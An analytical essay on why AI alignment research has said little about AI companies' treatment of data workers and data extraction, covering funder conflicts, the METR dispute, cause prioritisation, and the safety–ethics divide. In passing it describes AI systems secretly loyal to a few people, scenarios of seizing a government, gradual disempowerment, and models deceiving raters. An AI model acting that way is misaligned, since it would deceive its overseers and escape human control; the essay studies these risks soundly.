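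Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* traces the field's outlook to a small group of early writers and the donors close to them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which began work on the dangers of advanced AI in 2005, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford produced most of the field's early influential articles, which contain many of the concepts researchers still use. Campos and Schiff observe that the resulting philanthropy is unusually focused on technical rather than social issues, in contrast to climate change and animal welfare, which campaigners presented from early on as social problems. Donors may therefore have adopted this narrow focus from the people they chose to fund.

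Grants also can't directly explain what company researchers leave out of their papers. OpenAI paid the team behind InstructGPT, and no foundation had to approve their paper. At most, donors could have influenced them earlier in their careers, for example by paying for their training.

The argument is stronger as an explanation of why the silence has lasted. Once a donor can support 150 people through one staff member, students learn which subjects lead to jobs, and so do the people they later train. A student who wants to study raters' pay can still do it with another foundation's money, but will probably end up at a different kind of institute, with different colleagues, and no longer be seen as an alignment researcher. There is no public evidence that Coefficient has rejected proposals for such studies from alignment researchers, but anyone who never applied because they expected a refusal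 would have left no record.

### Donors who own part of AI companies

Donors to AI safety have owned shares in AI companies almost from the beginning. Campos and Schiff recount that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, MIRI's lead donor. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the largest donors to AI safety, led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz also took part.

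Moskovitz's stake is the best known. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites Forbes reporting that he and Tuna moved an Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle, which Forbes did not name, in early 2025. Forbes estimated the stake's value at $500 million that November and later put its size at no more than 0.8 per cent of the company. At the $965 billion valuation Anthropic reached in May 2026, 0.8 per cent would be worth $7.7 billion.

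Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in the foundation and bring him no personal benefit. That answers the charge that he is funding safety research to enrich himself, but a conflict of interest remains because the foundation can give away more money if Anthropic does well. A grantmaker who believes that each million dollars saves lives might be more reluctant to hurt the share price than one who only wanted personal wealth.

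Anthropic's founders could eventually give far more. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that all seven have pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth. In March 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer calculated that the pledges were worth $37.8 billion in total, using an estimate by Forbes that each founder owned about 1.8 per cent of the company.

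Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, an Associated Press report, gives the company's valuation as $1.5 trillion. If the founders still owned 1.8 per cent each, their pledges would come to about $150 billion. They could still change their minds or choose causes other than AI safety.

Anthropic itself also plans to give. It announced in October that it would put 5 per cent of its shares, worth $75 billion at the November valuation, into a public benefit fund (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Axios). The fund will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, which lets the fund give to charities or pay groups of people directly. Anthropic says it won't use the shares for lobbying or political donations. Much of Anthropic's safety research will stay inside the company, so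 the fund may matter less to alignment researchers than its size suggests.

Anthropic has mentioned work on AI's labour market effects as one use for the fund, and has already committed $200 million to studying and addressing them. Like the companies' research on job loss, this work concerns other employers' workers and not the people who rate Anthropic's models.

Similarly, a non-profit foundation holds 26 per cent of OpenAI and appoints its board. According to TNW, the foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026. Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, though the projection depends on the two companies' share sales. He has said that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

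### Capture without intent

In early 2026 a writer in the effective altruism movement argued that this money could weaken the oversight of Anthropic even if everyone involved was sincere. The movement steered people who worried about AI into AI companies, and some of those companies made them rich. They now donate to charities that their friends and advisers recommend, including organisations that assess the companies. This would work like the industrial selection that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe, because donors would only need to prefer groups whose work is compatible with Anthropic staying in business to groups that want it to stop.

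The writer considers a recipient captured when depending on the money makes it less able to publish findings that threaten the donor, whether or not it ever has such findings. The writer compares this to a drug company paying for the institute that evaluates its drugs. The institute's independence would be in doubt even if the drugs worked and the scientists were honest.

This definition makes capture hard to observe, because an institute that never finds fault with a good drug looks the same whether or not it could have. To the writer's credit, the argument includes predictions for the next five years. The writer expects money from Anthropic shares to provide more than 40 per cent of the funding of AI safety non-profits, and organisations that recommend binding limits on the development of advanced AI to grow more slowly than the rest. The writer also expects METR to grow more slowly than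 evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it finds a lot of money from governments or other sources outside the industry.

The writer would admit to being wrong if more than half of the funding came from outside the industry and research by safety organisations led to binding limits on Anthropic. These conditions overlap with the predictions. If Anthropic money made up 45 per cent of the funding and the rest came from outside the industry, the funding prediction and the first condition would both be met. Binding limits also depend on politicians, who might ignore excellent research or impose limits without consulting any. Comparing growth rates is more useful, but it requires deciding first which evaluators count as close to Anthropic.

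The argument depends on Anthropic's staff giving in broadly similar ways. The company employs thousands of people, and some may well support its critics. Transformer found that nearly 30 had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI lab combined. That shows a link with the movement, but 30 is a tiny fraction of the workforce. A better reason to expect similar giving is that the seven founders would together control a very large share of the money.

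Funding from governments and from foundations without ties to effective altruism could dilute the founders' influence, as could rules that keep donors out of grant decisions. Anthropic has already recognised the problem in its safety policy, which requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But reviewers who meet this requirement could still depend on donations from people who own shares in it. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the writing of the policy, has acknowledged that the company's employees could become a major source of donations for the non-profits that might do the reviewing.

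### The dispute over METR

A much cruder version of the argument became public in September 2026, when Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, claimed in a post on X that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, that both support METR, and that METR gives Anthropic favourable safety reviews. He also accused Anthropic of using fear of AI to raise the value of its shares, and wanted Congress to investigate. The post drew nearly five million views. Protos, a mainly cryptocurrency news site, reported the allegations without checking whether they were true.

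The replies dealt with parts of the accusation. Moskovitz repeated that he gains nothing personally. Berger wrote that the shares did not go to Coefficient. METR states in its published policy that it has never accepted payment for assessments that name a company, and that it aims for a broad range of independent donors. It doesn't take money from AI developers, although they give it extensive free access to their models for testing.

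These replies leave some questions open. Even if Coefficient doesn't hold the shares, their value can affect how much the family can give. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets but groups its private investments under general headings, so readers can't tell whether it owns Anthropic shares or what became of the stake. METR announced $71 million in new commitments over six months, and how much of that comes from people with a stake in Anthropic matters more than the personal connections Bass describes.

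The most serious charge is that the money changed METR's findings, and Bass's account of who funds whom can't establish that. Showing it would require a case in which METR judged an Anthropic model more favorably than other evaluators did with the same evidence. METR helped investigate OpenAI's agents, which shows that it will examine an AI company's failures, but OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival, so this doesn't settle whether the money affected METR's findings about Anthropic.

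The free access to models puts pressure on METR more plainly. METR can't test a model that a company refuses to share, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with developers whoever its donors are. That September, Anthropic agreed to give it eight weeks of access to employees and internal transcripts, so it had more to lose. Similar agreements could make evaluators much better able to report on a company's conduct, if the terms allow them to publish what they find.

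Bass's accusation concerns the independence of safety tests. Even if all of it were true, it would not explain why METR and the rest of the field have said so little about data workers.

### Timing and the size of the motive

The Anthropic fortune came too late to explain alignment research's silence about the conduct of AI companies, which began years earlier. Anthropic didn't exist when *Concrete Problems* came out, and it was about a year old when OpenAI published the InstructGPT paper. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their shares into the non-profit vehicle in 2025, and the founders' pledges only turned into tens of billions of dollars in 2026.

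Expected money can influence people before it arrives. Transformer reports that effective altruists were discussing how to prepare for Anthropic donations in December 2025. Coefficient is giving larger grants partly to prepare organisations for a possible wave of new donors. From about that time, a non-profit might hesitate to offend Anthropic's staff. This could discourage alignment researchers from discussing AI companies' conduct in future, but it can't explain why they said little about it in the previous ten years.

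Moskovitz's older fortune, from Facebook, would fit the timing better, because Open Philanthropy drew on it from the start. Facebook made its money from personal data and, like OpenAI, used Sama's workers in Kenya. But there is no sign that the source of Open Philanthropy's money influenced its list of research areas, and the Ford and MacArthur foundations, which support critics of technology companies, were also funded by business fortunes.

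Donors' conflicts of interest would also lead to silence on different subjects from the ones alignment research has neglected. Donors who wanted to protect their shares would worry much more about research that supports strict regulation than about research on wages. If better pay for raters cost Anthropic an extra $100 million a year, a foundation with 0.8 per cent of the company would bear $800,000 of that. If a law to slow down AI development halved Anthropic's value from $1.5 trillion, the same foundation would lose $6 billion.

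The AI safety community often discusses regulation but hardly ever labellers' wages. In its governance call, Coefficient sought work on limits that companies might have to accept, including "red lines" for training larger models. A conflict of interest might still determine which proposals for regulation it funds. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient could have had other reasons, such as doubts about the group's tactics, and a single refusal can't show which reason was decisive. Her accusation is at least about a policy that would cost Anthropic's shareholders a great deal of money, unlike higher pay for labellers.

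## The priority given to catastrophic risk

One explanation is that alignment researchers neglect the conduct of AI companies because they give priority to catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction. Many of them think that AI could kill everyone or permanently end human control. Someone with no employer to please and no shares to protect can believe this too, and can conclude that almost any other use of their time would be a mistake. Coefficient Giving limited its AI governance call to work related to global catastrophe, and it may have done so simply because it shares this priority.

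Reaching that conclusion takes both a belief that AI is dangerous and a way of comparing AI with the many other problems people worry about. Effective altruists call this comparison cause prioritisation.

### How the comparison works

80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation in the effective altruism movement, explains the method to the public. Its article *Our list of the most pressing world problems* puts power-seeking AI systems first. The organisation claims that extra work on the top problems can do 100 to 1,000 times more good than extra work on familiar causes such as education in rich countries. In 2016 it scored AI risk more than a thousand times higher than health in developing countries, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*.

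The scores combine three judgements. Scale is how much harm a problem does or could do. Tractability is the share of the problem that doubling the resources devoted to it would solve. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world’s problems* suggests 10 to 100 per cent where progress is easy and perhaps 1 per cent where it is slow. Neglect is how few people work on the problem, and it matters because a newcomer usually adds more to a small field than to a crowded one. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control.

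An invented example shows how the three fit together. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people alive, which is the low end of the range Christiano gave for an irreversible catastrophe. Suppose also that 1,000 people work on the problem, and that another 1,000 would remove 1 per cent of the danger, lowering the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 9.9 per cent. That is a reduction of one in a thousand, or one in a million for each newcomer. A foundation that spends $1 million to employ one newcomer for five years therefore saves 8,000 lives in expectation. This figure comes from multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous number of deaths, and in almost every possible future the grant saves nobody.

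The answer depends heavily on how many people already work on the problem. 80,000 Hours also says that fewer than 10,000 people work on reducing the risks from AI as a whole. If the example used 10,000 people, and doubling that number still removed 1 per cent of the danger, the same grant would save 800 lives.

If the foundation instead spends the $1 million on 1,000 data workers, and better pay and counselling make their lives a tenth better for a year, the workers gain the equivalent of 100 years of good life. If 50 such years count as one life saved, this grant does as much good as saving two people. The AI grant would still save eight people even if the estimate for it were a thousand times too high.

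Someone could do this arithmetic without any hostility to data workers and still believe that OpenAI should have paid the Kenyan labellers more. The labellers are also among the 8 billion people the AI grant is meant to protect.

But the ranking depends on which labour project is compared. Suppose the $1 million pays for a campaign with a one in ten chance of winning the same improvement for a million data workers. Its expected benefit is 10,000 years of good life, or 200 lives. The AI grant still does more good on the original estimate, but the campaign does more if that estimate is over 40 times too high. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, describe a common complaint that effective altruists favour individual donations over political action to change institutions. Such a preference could affect the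 ranking of data work, since reforms can reach far more people than direct help.

### Guesses, future people and justice

Critics have attacked several parts of this reasoning. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object first to the probabilities. We can estimate the chance of heads by tossing a coin many times, but we can't watch human-level AI arrive many times. The probabilities come from expert opinion, and Loi and colleagues think that putting them into a formula hides how little anyone knows.

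Effective altruists have had similar doubts. Taillandier and colleagues interviewed people in and around the movement, one of whom said that calculations about the distant future relied on "magic numbers". The interviewers also describe how Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority in 2015, after informal discussions with researchers and investors who had already raised the alarm about global catastrophic risks. Karnofsky concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise. Consulting people who were already worried was a reasonable way to learn the case for worrying, but it was unlikely to show how many informed people disagreed.

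80,000 Hours replies that it is far from certain of its ranking, and that refusing to compare problems only means choosing between them without much thought. This is a good answer to anyone who wants no comparisons at all, but a weaker defence of the particular ranking, because errors in the estimates don't cancel out. If a donor compares twenty causes by rough estimates and picks the highest, the winner's estimate is probably too high. The problem is worst for causes where the guesses vary most, and AI catastrophe is surely one of those.

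The second objection concerns longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or even most heavily, in what we do now. Loi and colleagues argue that, on this view, even a 1 per cent chance of affecting countless future generations outweighs any benefit to people alive today. That fairly describes the strongest longtermist arguments, but the example of the 8,000 lives doesn't depend on them, because it counts only living people. 80,000 Hours also says that AI risks would plausibly stay at the top of its list without any concern for future generations, provided AI transforms the world as soon as 2030. If someone also rejects that forecast, the organisation's other controversial assumptions and its concern for animals, the top problem might be global health, but it still wouldn't be data work.

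The objection from justice is harder to answer within the method. The sums for the AI grant and for the labellers both count how much better lives go, but leave out who caused the harm and who profits from it. Loi and colleagues say that on a rights-based view, benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation. A hospital that underpays its cleaners can't excuse itself by pointing to the patients it saves. Likewise, the fact that extinction would be worse than low pay doesn't reduce OpenAI's obligations to the people who label its data.

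A defender can reply that cause prioritisation is advice about where to put *extra* money and effort, not a list of everyone's obligations. A donor may owe the labellers nothing in particular and be free to help whomever they can help most. But this reply doesn't excuse researchers who hire raters from publishing what they paid, which takes one sentence in a paper they are already writing.

### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts people

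Ranking data work low is different from distracting others from it. A donor could privately rank it low without affecting what anyone else thinks, and a newspaper could draw attention away from present harms with extinction stories its editors don't believe. The accusation of distraction became common during the quarrels of 2023, when a *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

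In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the accusation in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

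Readers of the catastrophic headlines became more worried about catastrophe. On a five-point scale, they rated AI's capability to cause it 0.28 points higher than the control group did in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third. They didn't consistently become less worried about immediate harms. In the second experiment they rated the impact of such harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses. In the third experiment they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. Participants in every group thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophic ones and more likely to do so.

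This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes the public stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but it is easy to overstate. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the experiments and concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, where she said that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

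The experiments measured the opinions of people who had just read a few headlines. Participants could rate every risk as serious, but funders and researchers have limited money and time. Grants and careers could therefore move from immediate harms to catastrophic risks even if the public isn't distracted. The immediate harms in the study were mostly effects of AI systems, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, so the results don't show whether talk of extinction draws attention away from what companies pay their data workers.

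Campaigners worried about AI have found that they reach the public better by talking about near-term harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argues that concern rises when campaigners talk about harms close to people's own lives, such as harms to employment, relationships and mental health. Campaigners who followed this advice would talk much more about the present but might still never mention data workers, because most of their audience don't do that kind of work.

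### Whether it steers money

In their AlgorithmWatch paper, Loi and colleagues argue that the emphasis on long-term risk affects resources as well as opinions. They cite OpenAI's grants for research on controlling superhuman systems, the British government's Alignment Project, and Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety. Their total for Open Philanthropy's spending comes from a 2023 LessWrong post. They also describe a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy that placed a technology specialist with the American senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

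Critics also argue that worries about the distant future suit AI companies, which will keep making profits if AI stays under control and will have no use for them if it doesn't. In their view, companies can look responsible by funding safety research while avoiding blame for the harms they are causing now.

The examples show that concern about catastrophe attracts money and gives its supporters access to politicians. They do not show that it takes resources from work on present harms, which would require knowing where the money would otherwise have gone. Moskovitz and Tuna, for example, might have spent theirs on malaria. In August 2023, a few months after warnings of extinction made headlines, the Ford Foundation gave new grants to two organisations that work on present harms, DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League. President Biden's executive order on AI that October also dealt with bias,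 privacy and lost jobs. These cases do not rule out a loss elsewhere, but they are evidence against a simple trade-off between the two.

The point about convenience holds for general warnings of extinction but not for calls for a law to slow down AI development. Such a law would cost investors so much that a company might well prefer its critics to concentrate on wages.

Steering is more plausible among young researchers than in government budgets. 80,000 Hours tries to influence which careers people choose, and says it aims to get most people who engage with its advice to try for one of its top problems. A computer science student who might have studied data work could read its list and go into alignment instead. Calling that distraction implies that the student didn't understand the choice. It would be persuasion, but it would still leave one fewer person studying data work. Nobody seems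 to have measured how often this happens.

AlgorithmWatch investigates the conditions of workers who train AI and also says that it takes long-term risks seriously, so concern about the future doesn't prevent an organisation from studying labour. It objects to letting one concern override the others.

### Concentration of power as a test

If the priority given to catastrophe explains the field's choice of subjects, alignment researchers can be expected to take up a criticism of companies once someone connects it to catastrophe. Concentration of power is a good test. Whittaker and others had criticized companies on this point for years, and in 2025 people concerned with AI safety began to give the criticism much more attention.

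*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humans could permanently lose influence over their societies without any AI rebelling. It starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states now serve human wishes fairly well, partly because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people's work. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content.

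If AI does most of the work, institutions depend less on people and have less reason to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which can more easily ignore their citizens. Companies that profit from replacing workers can also use the money to influence politicians and public opinion, which helps them replace more workers. Eventually people might be unable to secure even basic necessities. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked, so aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

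Kulveit and colleagues keep much of the earlier criticism. They explain how economic power turns into political power, cite the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence governments and culture, and observe that AI companies have an incentive to oppose some regulation. They also propose progressive taxes on AI revenue, which critics of the companies might welcome. Like Couldry and Mejias, they are concerned with a whole social system rather than a few badly run firms.

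*Gradual Disempowerment* sets aside the question of who owns AI companies now. It notes that earlier debate often concerned AI concentrating power in a small group of humans, and considers instead the possibility that humans in general lose power to AI systems. The companies matter much less in this account. Whittaker describes technology companies choosing to silence critics and shape research, whereas in *Gradual Disempowerment* companies mostly respond to competition, and a firm that refused to replace its staff with AI would lose to one that replaced them. This may better explain what drives the process, but it leaves little room to blame any company for what it has done.

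Kulveit and colleagues also set justice aside, saying in a footnote that they do not mean to argue about whether present institutions "are ethical or just". The claim that economies serve people fairly well is easier to accept in general than from the position of the labellers in Nairobi. When they explain why firms will prefer AI to people, they say that human labour comes with minimum wages and safety standards, but those labellers had no universal minimum wage.

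*Gradual Disempowerment* treats colonialism similarly. It illustrates what all humans might face with the example of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions may be flourishing while they remain marginal within modern states. Mahelona and colleagues, by contrast, had asked what OpenAI was already doing to an Indigenous language.

80,000 Hours kept more of the focus on people. In *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), it put AI-enabled power grabs near the top. Its profile of the subject, Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* (2025), begins with the present, when the three richest men own about $1 trillion, and calls this "a problem in its own right". It then describes how a few people might use AI to take over a government in the future, for example by training military systems to be secretly loyal to them. The main illustration follows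 an invented company, Apex AI, from a breakthrough in 2029 to effective control of the American government by 2035. Hadshar stresses that she has no real company in mind.

Hadshar's case that the problem is neglected depends on how narrowly she defines it. She acknowledges that many people in governments, universities and civil society work on the concentration of power, but counts only a few dozen who work on the risk that AI will cause an extreme form of it. A wider definition that included the work of the AI Now Institute and competition lawyers would make the problem look less neglected. A similarly narrow definition could make data work look neglected too, because unions and labour ministries employ many people but very few of them specialise in the people who label data for AI.

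Overall, the test favours the explanation. The subject rose in the field's priorities when people argued that it could lead to a permanent disaster, while the older criticism of present conduct mostly did not. Employment might account for some of this, since *Gradual Disempowerment* lists affiliations with universities, non-profits and a government research agency, but no AI company. But fear of an employer can't explain why people outside the companies said so little about what those companies were already doing.

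### Why data work and data extraction were left behind

Concentration of power was an easy concern for alignment researchers to adopt because they already feared something like it. Hadshar notes that the humans who control an AI could seize power in some of the same ways as a misaligned AI. Low wages for raters had no similar link to the field's existing fears, because underpaying raters does not make extinction more likely.

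One can invent connections between the treatment of data workers and catastrophic risk. Exhausted raters might miss signs that a model is deceiving them, or a badly paid contractor might accept a bribe to tamper with training data. These arguments would probably interest alignment researchers, but they would turn a complaint about pay into a question about security. The company could then respond by checking the data more carefully without raising pay.

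Lack of a link to catastrophe can't be the whole reason data work is passed over, because 80,000 Hours also lists factory farming and global health among its core problems, and both involve present suffering on a very large scale. 80,000 Hours says that about 10 million people in poorer countries die each year of illnesses that are very cheap to prevent or manage. Data work has neither the possible death toll of an AI catastrophe nor the cheap, proven remedies of global health, so a donor who compares causes this way will pass over it.

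Alignment researchers do study some present harms, such as the toxic and biased answers that the InstructGPT team measured. A researcher might call this practice for the real problem, since a method that stops a chatbot from flattering its users may help stop a more capable system from deceiving them. That is a good reason to study how models behave now, but not to study wages. Concern about catastrophe therefore reinforces the field's definition of its problem, which had already directed attention to the model.

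Data extraction is the more puzzling omission, because it fits the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* quite well. If people have influence over powerful institutions because those institutions need them, it matters that AI companies need recordings of people's speech and copies of their writing. A community that can refuse to hand these over has bargaining power, as Te Hiku Media had when it turned down companies that wanted its Māori data. Kulveit and colleagues discuss AI-generated text ending up in training data, and they propose many ways of preserving human influence, from faster democratic processes to AI delegates that would represent people's interests, but they don't include control over one's own data.

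## The separation between AI safety and AI ethics

Alignment researchers may also have passed over data work and data extraction because they seldom read or met the people who criticized these practices. Most of those critics work in AI ethics, which has its own conferences, funders and university departments. On this explanation, too few people or papers connected the two fields for the criticisms to reach alignment researchers. This could have happened even if no researcher feared an employer or had shares to protect.

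This explanation works only if the two communities really are separate and criticisms of AI companies would have spread between them had they been closer.

### The quarrels of 2022 and 2023

In late 2022, soon after Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, Timnit Gebru published an essay in WIRED called "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'". Bankman-Fried had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. Gebru argued that the movement's money was helping to build the systems its members said they feared.

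On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the paper on large language models that Google had asked Gebru to withdraw. Nine days later Gebru and her co-authors Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a reply, saying that the letter dwelt on hypothetical risks and ignored the harm companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, stealing data and concentrating power in a few hands.

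Alignment researchers had mostly not addressed those three complaints, which four well-known critics now put to the supporters of one of the most widely read documents about AI risk. The institute replied that it was also concerned about present harms, including discrimination, effects on labour and the concentration of economic power. The reply was conciliatory, but the letter called for a pause in training, which would not have changed what companies paid their raters.

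Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, call the worst of these exchanges "radical confrontation". Some critics attributed bad intentions to the founders of AI safety, while some people on the safety side dismissed AI ethics as non-technical and irrelevant to humanity's long-term future. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think this discourages newcomers, who find hostility instead of the argument they expected, and crowds out people with mixed or uncertain views.

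The hostility gave researchers on each side a reason to stop reading the other, but it also made the criticisms hard to miss. An alignment researcher in 2020 could plausibly have been unaware of ghost work. By the end of spring 2023, Perrigo's article and the reply to the pause letter had both come out, and ignorance was a much less likely reason for silence.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure the separation in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* by mapping who writes papers with whom. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, nine on machine learning or language processing in general, two on AI ethics, and one on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They searched the papers for 114 keywords typical of AI safety, such as "reward hacking", and 102 typical of AI ethics, such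 as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to discard papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of keywords, so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. By this count, 2,874 papers were pure safety (a score of 1), 2,959 were pure ethics (a score of 0), and only 609 were mixed. They also labelled authors from their papers' scores, and drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two papers.

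In this network, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within one community. The figure was 73.5 per cent for safety researchers alone and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers alone. Roytburg and Miller describe the people in these collaborations as "exclusively focused" on one field.

That description can't be right, because 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, or 51 per cent, were mixed. The paper does not explain how these authors enter the 83.1 per cent, but one can work out most of the answer. Suppose 100 collaborations cross the divide. If 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations are with each other, there are about 277 collaborations within safety. The same reasoning gives about 214 within ethics. Together these are 491 of the 591 collaborations, or 83.1 per cent. The result matches the paper's figure exactly only if every collaboration is within safety, within ethics or between the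 two, so mixed authors were not counted as a third group.

Roytburg and Miller can't simply have dropped the mixed authors either. Someone who has written only pure safety papers can't have written one with someone who has written only pure ethics papers, since the joint paper would have made at least one of them mixed. Without the mixed authors, no collaboration would cross the divide and the figure would be 100 per cent. Most likely, they assigned each mixed author to the nearer side. A researcher with a score of 0.6 would then count as a safety researcher, and the 83.1 per cent would measure how often collaborators lean the same way.

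Collaborators will often get the same label because an author's label comes from their papers. For example, two students who write both of their papers together get the same label, whatever their interests. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but this doesn't remove the problem, because shuffling also breaks the link between a label and the papers it came from. If people had chosen collaborators without regard to community, about half of all collaborations would have stayed within one community. The true effect of the divide probably lies between that and 83.1 per cent.

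The 51 per cent figure is also shaky, and probably overstates how many people work in both fields. The safety keywords include "testing" and "validation", so a paper on fairness that mentions testing can count as mixed. Researchers who build hate speech filters count as ethics researchers, though many of them have no objection to AI companies.

### The 5 per cent who connect the fields

Roytburg and Miller's other well-known finding is that "just 5% of papers" account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields, but the figures behind it are for authors rather than papers. Roytburg and Miller looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors, about 230 people, were on 88.1 per cent of these chains.

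Most networks of collaborators depend on a few prolific people, so this concentration does not by itself show a fragile link between two hostile camps. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels, the same 5 per cent were still on 86.4 per cent of the chains. The divide accounts for only 1.7 percentage points of the concentration.

They also counted how many pairs of researchers could reach each other through a chain of at most five links. Among safety researchers, 23.6 per cent of pairs could. Between safety and ethics researchers the figure was 16.9 per cent, compared with the 21.5 per cent they expected by chance, so the separation at these conferences is real but modest. Among ethics researchers it was only 15 per cent. An ethics researcher was therefore slightly more likely to be connected in this way to a random safety researcher than to a random ethics researcher,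 which suggests that ethics research is scattered across many small groups.

The separation may be wider in the preprints, journals and company reports that Roytburg and Miller excluded, where much alignment research first appears. Anthropic's 2022 paper on training its assistant, for example, came out as a preprint. Their study also measured collaboration, but people can read one another's work without writing together. Counting how often alignment papers cite Gray and Suri on ghost work, or Mohamed and colleagues on colonialism, would test more directly whether their arguments reached alignment researchers.

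### Forums, friends and prizes

Many alignment researchers hardly use conferences. Transformer reports that they often publish first on LessWrong or on the more selective Alignment Forum, where new members need the trust of existing ones. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, collected the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding the usual machine learning conferences. Some said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Others said they didn't know how to write conference papers, or were too busy.

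Some of this isolation began as a response to rejection. Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". People whom universities did not take seriously had good reason to build their own institutions, and those who expected human-level AI within a few years wanted to move quickly.

Friendships hold the community together too. According to Transformer, safety researchers in the San Francisco area almost always have close friends, colleagues or partners who work in the same office or at a leading AI company. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said that when he was vetting applicants for his new team, people he already knew were much easier to deal with. A sociologist who studies data workers would be a stranger to a recruiter like him. Friendships with company staff could also make criticizing a company feel like criticizing friends, although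 Transformer's sources generally thought people handled such tensions in good faith.

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They write in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024) that the community maintains itself through web forums and careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

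Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who is worried about the ethics of her subject. She joins a student society, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows the forums. Then she takes a job building language models at a technology company, and in her spare time reads papers from the forums on making such models safer. She never has to decide against studying data workers. She began with a general concern about ethics, and every book, forum and job led her towards the same problems. Prizes can have a similar effect, because they pay newcomers to work on questions someone in the community has already chosen.

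This is a convincing account of how a field can pass on its priorities. But Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out AI ethics, so their article can't show that AI safety is more closed than other fields. AI ethics has its own reading lists, conferences and friendships.

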